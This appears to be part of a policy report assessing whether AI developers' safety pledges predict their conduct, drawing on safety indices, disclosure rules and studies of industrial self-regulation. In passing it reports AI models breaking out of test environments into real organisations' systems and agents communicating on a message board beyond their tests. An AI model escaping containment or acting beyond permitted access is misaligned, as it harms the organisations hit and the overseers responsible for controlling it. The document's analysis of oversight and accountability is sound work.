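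The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, published its latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause near danger thresholds. The industry did worst on existential safety, which concerns keeping very capable systems under human control.

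Five companies answered the institute's questionnaire, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that companies showed they cared by taking part. But answering a questionnaire takes little effort, and Tegmark has an interest in his index being influential. The top grade has barely moved, from C in December 2024 to C+ in each of the three editions since. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the latest edition even though the reviewers criticised it for weakening a commitment, and it may have risen because other companies got worse.

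The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 based only on what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The StarCoder project, 85 | Adobe, 33 |
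| December 2025 | 13 | About 40 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

The 2024 edition gives the best evidence that grading can change what companies do. The researchers asked developers to submit reports, and each developer disclosed something new on almost 17 indicators on average. But by December 2025 the average score had fallen most of the way back, partly because of new companies and tougher indicators, so the averages are not strictly comparable. Still, Meta, which had led the first ranking, fell from 60 to 31.

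The researchers also found that the large frontier developers they graded clustered in the middle. They suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. That would explain why grading gets companies to answer surveys and publish basic documents but has not raised the top grade.

### Objections to the grades

Critics of the Safety Index can point to the graders' known views. The institute has long called for strong action against catastrophic risk, and Axios notes that several reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. The institute also received $10 million from Musk in 2015, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. A panel with these concerns may grade everyone harshly, so a C+ reflects the panel's standard as much as Anthropic's practices. The ranking is more trustworthy. Musk's own company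 failed and OpenAI tied for second, which is hard to explain by loyalty to Musk or resentment of OpenAI. SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks also put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, although its staff share many of the institute's concerns.

Mistral objected that the index penalises open models. Its customers can download its models and add whatever safety controls they need, so Mistral argues that it should not be judged by the controls it applies itself. It also sees independent scrutiny of open models as a check on a few powerful companies. The objection is partly fair for safeguards against misuse, which are easier for an index to credit when a company runs the model on its own servers. But users can also remove the safeguards from an open model, and Mistral cannot recall it, so testing before release is more important. Openness also does not explain why Mistral left the survey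 unanswered, or why its score in the Transparency Index fell from 55 to 18, since that index rewards disclosure.

The most serious objection is that companies can improve their documents without changing their practice. The Safety Index relies mainly on public documents and companies' own reports. When it appeared in July 2026, Anthropic's models had already broken into real systems, Gemini had entered three companies' systems, and OpenAI's agents had been using their message board for weeks. The graders could not have known about these incidents. Anthropic did not know about its own models' break-ins either, so it would have answered even a better questionnaire honestly but incorrectly.

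Investigators with access to a company's records can find much more. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, examined the behaviour of OpenAI's models and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's own report. Anthropic has since given METR access to transcripts beyond the period of Anthropic's incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. These investigators still depend on the company for access.

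## Which responses predict real safety practice?

Outsiders who grade frontier developers mostly see documents, so they can't easily tell which promises lead to safer conduct. Researchers studying some older industries had better evidence because they could count results such as pounds of toxic emissions, accidents, shares bought back or people promoted. Their studies show which companies kept their word and what those companies had in common. Some of those common traits may help predict what frontier developers will do.

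### Promises about pollution and accidents

The US Environmental Protection Agency offers lighter penalties to facilities that find and report their own violations. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined a sample of facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which followed through on a commitment to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

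The two findings about enforcement are compatible. A facility that regulators inspect often can expect them to notice a broken promise, while one that makes a promise only to escape punishment may stop trying once the threat has passed. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* quotes a related paper by the same two researchers. On average, regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that committed to police themselves, and those facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But the researchers found strong evidence of this improvement only at facilities with clean records and none at those with worse records, so a commitment alone was a poor reason to reduce scrutiny.

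Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical makers' trade association, is a harder test. The association created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much, and a campaign to save office paper could have counted. Each year, chief executives signed an assessment of their own company's progress. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

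In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Both members and non-members had to report their toxic emissions to the government. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then compared each facility's emissions with what its size and type of product would predict.

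Dirtier firms were more likely to join the programme, and members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The second result is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself. That comparison can estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not sped up its members' progress.

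Members might have polluted more even without the programme. To deal with this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. They used data on 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local politics forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure does not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

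They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this would offset roughly four years of that decline. The estimate would be wrong if Dow carried cleaner technology from one plant to the other. The earlier version found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in a related measure, and only in some of its calculations. The size of the harm is therefore much less certain than the lack of a benefit.

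The same programme seems to have prevented accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated from 2,963 plants that membership reduced accidents by 69.3 per cent, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the effect may have been much smaller. Companies had their own strong reason to avoid accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, also by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, put the American chemical industry's losses from them at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Owners of wrecked plants bear much of that loss, unlike the harm from routine pollution, which falls mostly on the neighbours.

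From 2005, the association required its members to get certified by an outside body. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Certification may still have had benefits that these studies didn't detect. One possible reason for the results is that the codes prescribed procedures, and a company can follow those procedures and be certified without reducing its emissions.

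Responsible Care may still have given its members the reputational protection they wanted. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. A joint programme can therefore protect an industry's reputation whether or not it reduces pollution.

*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) studied Climate Challenge, an agreement without sanctions between American electric utilities and the Department of Energy to reduce greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2000. Utilities that joined early cut their emissions more than non-participants did, but late joiners did not. Overall, participants' emission reductions did not differ significantly from those of non-participants.

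Joining early partly reflected other differences between utilities. Early joiners faced more political pressure in their states, depended more on regulators, were more visible and had already invested more in environmental improvements. Delmas and Montes-Sancho argue that these pressures explain why early joiners did real work while late joiners often took part in name only. If they are right, persuading a reluctant utility to join sooner would not have made it cleaner.

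### Buybacks and diversity programmes

When a company announces that it will buy back some of its own shares, its share price usually rises. The plan states how many shares the company may buy but not when, and the company does not have to buy any. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed the buyback plans of large American corporations over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Companies were less likely to carry out their plans if the chief executive had power over the board, or if their leaders had learned, from experience or from ties to other firms, that a company could announce a policy without following through.

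Firms showing signs of financial distress were also less likely to follow through on announced share buybacks, according to an Illinois News Bureau report on a study of more than 7,600 programmes announced between 1980 and 2000.

From January 2004, American regulators required companies to disclose each quarter how many of their own shares they had bought, which made it possible to see whether they were following through on announced buybacks. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) tracked 365 buyback programmes announced that year and found that companies were more likely to complete them than before the rule. Other things may also have changed in 2004, so this before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the rule.

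In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared the diversity programmes of 708 private American workplaces, using a survey of each workplace's practices and federal records of its workforce from 1971 to 2002. Training managers about bias and evaluating them on diversity did least to increase the share of white women, black women and black men in management. Mentoring and networking had modest effects. The broadest increases followed when an employer made someone responsible for diversity, for example by appointing diversity staff or a committee. Training and mentoring also worked better in workplaces that had done this. Employers that appoint such staff may already be more committed to diversity, so the appointment may not explain the whole difference.

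### Six candidate predictors

These studies suggest six things to look for in a company that makes a safety promise. They don't all transfer equally well to AI.

| Predictor | Evidence from other industries | How well it should transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Credible enforcement | Facilities kept their commitments more often under close inspection, but less often when they had committed under threat | Well, for conduct that inspectors can observe |
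| Past compliance | Self-policing went with fewer toxic events only at facilities with clean records | Well, once regulators have built up a record |
| Early adoption | Early joiners of Climate Challenge cut emissions more; late joiners did not | Poorly |
| Outside verification | Companies completed more buybacks once they had to disclose purchases; certification did not measurably help in chemicals | Well for things outsiders can count, poorly for the rest |
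| A named person with authority | Workplaces that made someone responsible for diversity saw the broadest gains | Plausibly, but nobody has tested it |
| Fit with commercial interest | Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution | Well |

### Enforcement and past compliance

The clearest evidence that enforcement works on AI developers comes from cases where the demand was precise. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks just before the Seoul deadline, which only critics were enforcing, and Anthropic withdrew two models when the US government ordered it to. But publishing a framework is easy, and the order left Anthropic little choice. Neither case shows how a developer treats a burdensome duty that outsiders can't easily observe.

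In late 2026 OpenAI faces a federal inquiry, a suit by California and a probable European investigation, but nobody routinely inspects its tests. If Short and Toffel's distinction between inspection and threats applies to AI companies as it does to polluting facilities, new promises that OpenAI makes in this position are less trustworthy than promises from a company that inspectors visit regularly. An inspector could check whether a test environment is cut off from the internet, whether monitoring is on and whether outside testers got the time they were promised. Inspection would be less useful for determining whether a model is dangerous, because the tests themselves are poor.

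A company's record best predicts its later conduct on the same duty. xAI missed its own deadline for a finished framework in 2025 and has published no account of any later revision, so its record on explaining its policy has been consistently poor. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored highest on the White House commitments, and models from all three later broke into real organisations' systems. This comparison is a little unfair, since a developer whose models were bad at hacking could not have had such an accident. Even so, good scores for published evidence did not mean that these companies had isolated their tests properly.

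The facilities' records in Short and Toffel's research came from official oversight. Almost no comparable records exist yet for AI companies. California's suit and the European inquiry could produce the first such findings, and regulators could then check whether companies with violations are less likely to keep their later promises.

### Silent revisions after SB 53

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. Zhu compared how completely companies described their changes before and after that date. Under the strict reading, companies made 92 of 153 material changes (60 per cent) silently before the law took effect, and 160 of 239 (67 per cent) afterwards. The rate should have fallen if the duty to justify changes had made companies' accounts more complete.

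The earlier figure comes from only three pairs of versions and the later one from five, and Zhu draws no causal conclusion. The companies also differ. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only after the law, and OpenAI only before it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the only companies on both sides:

| Company | Before SB 53 | After SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44 of 79 silent (56%) | 58 of 86 silent (67%) |
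| Google DeepMind | 24 of 32 silent (75%) | 13 of 27 silent (48%) |
| Both together | 68 of 111 silent (61%) | 71 of 113 silent (63%) |

The combined rate hardly changed because the two companies' rates moved in opposite directions. Each company's change could easily reflect the kind of revision it made. Anthropic, for example, was abandoning its promise to pause, while DeepMind made a much smaller revision. With only one revision per company before and after the law, we can't separate the law's effect from the effect of what was being revised.

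The result is also a weak test of enforcement, because a company can give the reasons SB 53 requires without listing what changed, and no public penalty under the law is known. xAI's revision of June 2026 is a more direct warning sign. It contained 44 material changes, and Zhu found no account of it, although the law had been in effect for about five months. xAI may have published a justification that Zhu did not find. If it didn't, and the state takes no action, other developers will learn that they can easily ignore the duty to justify their changes.

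The rate did not fall, which casts doubt on whether a duty to give reasons will by itself make revisions easier to follow. This result is very weak evidence about whether a law with regular inspections would change safety practice.

### Early joiners and the Frontier Model Forum

Among AI developers, the evidence on whether early adoption predicts safety practice is mixed. Early signers of the White House commitments, except Inflection, scored higher than later ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks well before the Seoul deadline. In SaferAI's later assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second, but DeepMind scored a point lower than Meta, which had published just before the deadline.

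Early adopters in AI had a head start, as they did in Climate Challenge. When OpenAI promised the White House that it would have outsiders test its models, it had already done so with GPT-4 months earlier. How early a company signed therefore seems to reflect mainly what it was already doing and how much attention it was getting. It is of little use for predicting whether the company will keep more demanding promises. Anthropic, for example, was the first company to publish a framework, and it later dropped the promise to pause.

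Membership of the Frontier Model Forum gives a more striking pattern. As Wang and colleagues point out, the Forum's six members took the top six places among the sixteen White House signatories. Suppose that membership had nothing to do with the scores, so that any six companies were equally likely to come top. The number of different groups of six among sixteen companies is:

(16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11) ÷ (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 8,008

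Only one of these groups consists of the six members, so the probability is 1 in 8,008, or about 0.012 per cent.

That figure overstates the evidence, because nobody predicted the pattern before seeing the scores. Researchers could also have grouped the companies by age, location, size or main product, and would have noticed if any of those groups had filled the top places. If there were 50 groups of six that they might have found interesting, the probability that at least one would fill the top six places by luck could be as high as 50 in 8,008, or 0.6 per cent. Luck is still an unlikely explanation.

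Even if we rule out luck, the Forum may not have caused the high scores. Its members' size may have helped, although Apple and Nvidia are also very large and scored only 13 and 50 per cent. The type of business may matter more. Wang and colleagues note that some commitments suited some signatories badly. For example, companies that largely don't develop models promised to protect model weights, whereas all six Forum members do develop models.

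Members also got up to two points directly for their membership, through the indicators on information-sharing forums, but this doesn't explain the ranking. If every member lost both points and non-members lost none, Amazon and Meta would fall from 67 to 60 per cent, still ahead of IBM, the highest-scoring non-member, at 53.

Cause and effect may also run the other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, perhaps because they were already interested in safety policy. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, so researchers could compare what the two companies published before and after. But both also signed the Seoul promise that month, which would make it hard to isolate the Forum's effect.

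### Verification, authority and commercial interest

OpenAI pledged an amount of computing power to its superalignment team without giving a schedule, much as companies do when they announce share buybacks. A rule like the one for buybacks could have settled whether the team received it, by requiring OpenAI to disclose each quarter how much computing the team had used. The same approach would work for the number of days outside testers had with a model, or the number of incidents in which a model escaped its test environment.

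Measuring outcomes wouldn't work as well for the risk that a model helps somebody build a weapon, because nobody can count that. But the certification results from the chemical industry are a reason to be cautious about relying on audits instead. The companies that signed the Joint Commitment are due to engage outside auditors by the end of 2026. If those auditors confirm only that each company has controls and follows them, they may find everything in order while the danger stays the same. METR and Redwood Research examined what OpenAI's models had done in the Hugging Face attack, which is closer to measuring a chemical plant's emissions than to checking whether it follows a code of practice.

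Auditors also need somebody who can act on their findings. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Tuck School of Business' summary of Andrew King's research, lists features of effective programmes, including impartial checks, a forum for revising the rules, and pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body, which twice showed its own assessment of a member to the government's nuclear regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would certify auditors, but it would not have a regulator's backing.

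The studies by Kalev and colleagues and by Westphal and Zajac both suggest asking who inside a company can insist that it keep a promise. A job title alone does not give someone that power. The superalignment team had two well-known leaders, but according to press reports the company turned down the team's requests for computing power. Ethics staff interviewed at other technology companies could often measure a problem but could not make a product team fix it.

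OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts is more promising, because it specifies who decides whether to pause, and at what point. Nobody outside OpenAI knows yet whether those people have used it against a senior manager's wishes. Westphal and Zajac's results suggest looking at the board too. A committee of OpenAI's board can reverse the leaders' decision to release a model, but this gives little protection if the committee never disagrees with a forceful chief executive.

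Commercial interest fits the AI evidence best. Every White House signatory reported its model's capabilities, which help sell the model, but even OpenAI left out some of the limitations. Anthropic kept its existing protection for model weights but turned the far more expensive protection against state attackers into a recommendation. OpenAI strengthened its test environments after an accident that led to investigations and lawsuits against it.

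The chemical studies suggest that developers will work hardest on dangers that cost them money. An agent that breaks out of a test is like an explosion at a chemical company's own plant, since it damages the developer as well as the victim, so we should expect developers to improve the isolation of their tests fairly quickly. A model that slightly raises the risk of an attack years later is more like routine pollution, because strangers bear most of the harm and may never trace it to one company. We should expect slower progress on such risks unless liability or regulation makes the developer pay.

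Commercial interest predicts which duties companies will tend to neglect, but not what one company will do in a particular case. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and delayed general sales when its framework probably didn't require this, and it activated its ASL-3 safeguards before it had shown that they were necessary. The buyback research suggests that a company under financial strain will follow through less, yet OpenAI suspended training twice while investors were unhappy with its growth. Both companies may have judged that an accident would be worse for them than the delay.

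### A dozen companies, judged by their documents

All of these tests on AI are limited by the small number of companies. The chemical studies used hundreds or thousands of plants, whereas only about a dozen AI developers have published frameworks. If six of twelve companies had a powerful safety officer and those six took the top six places in a ranking, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 924. If one of the six fell outside the top half, the probability of a result at least that good would rise to 4 per cent. With two outside, it would be 28 per cent, so a real pattern with only two exceptions could be mistaken for chance.

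The predictors also overlap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were early to publish frameworks, belong to the Forum and train some of the most capable models. When they do better than other companies, we can't tell which of these features made the difference. A study of chemical plants can compare a large member with a large non-member that makes the same product, but no company comparable to OpenAI has stayed out of the Forum.

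A second limit is that the White House scores, the assessments of frameworks and the silent revision rate all rely on what companies publish, which can be misleading. In the chemical industry, members of Responsible Care had adopted detailed codes and filed yearly assessments signed by their chief executives, so a grader who read only documents would probably have ranked them above non-members. But in the emissions data, members started out dirtier than non-members and improved no faster.

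Better reporting can also make a careful company look worse. King and Lenox acknowledged that members of Responsible Care might have seemed dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more accurately. The same could happen in AI. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching more than 141,000 test runs, and a developer that never searches has fewer incidents to report. To compare companies by their incidents, regulators will first have to make every developer search in the same way.
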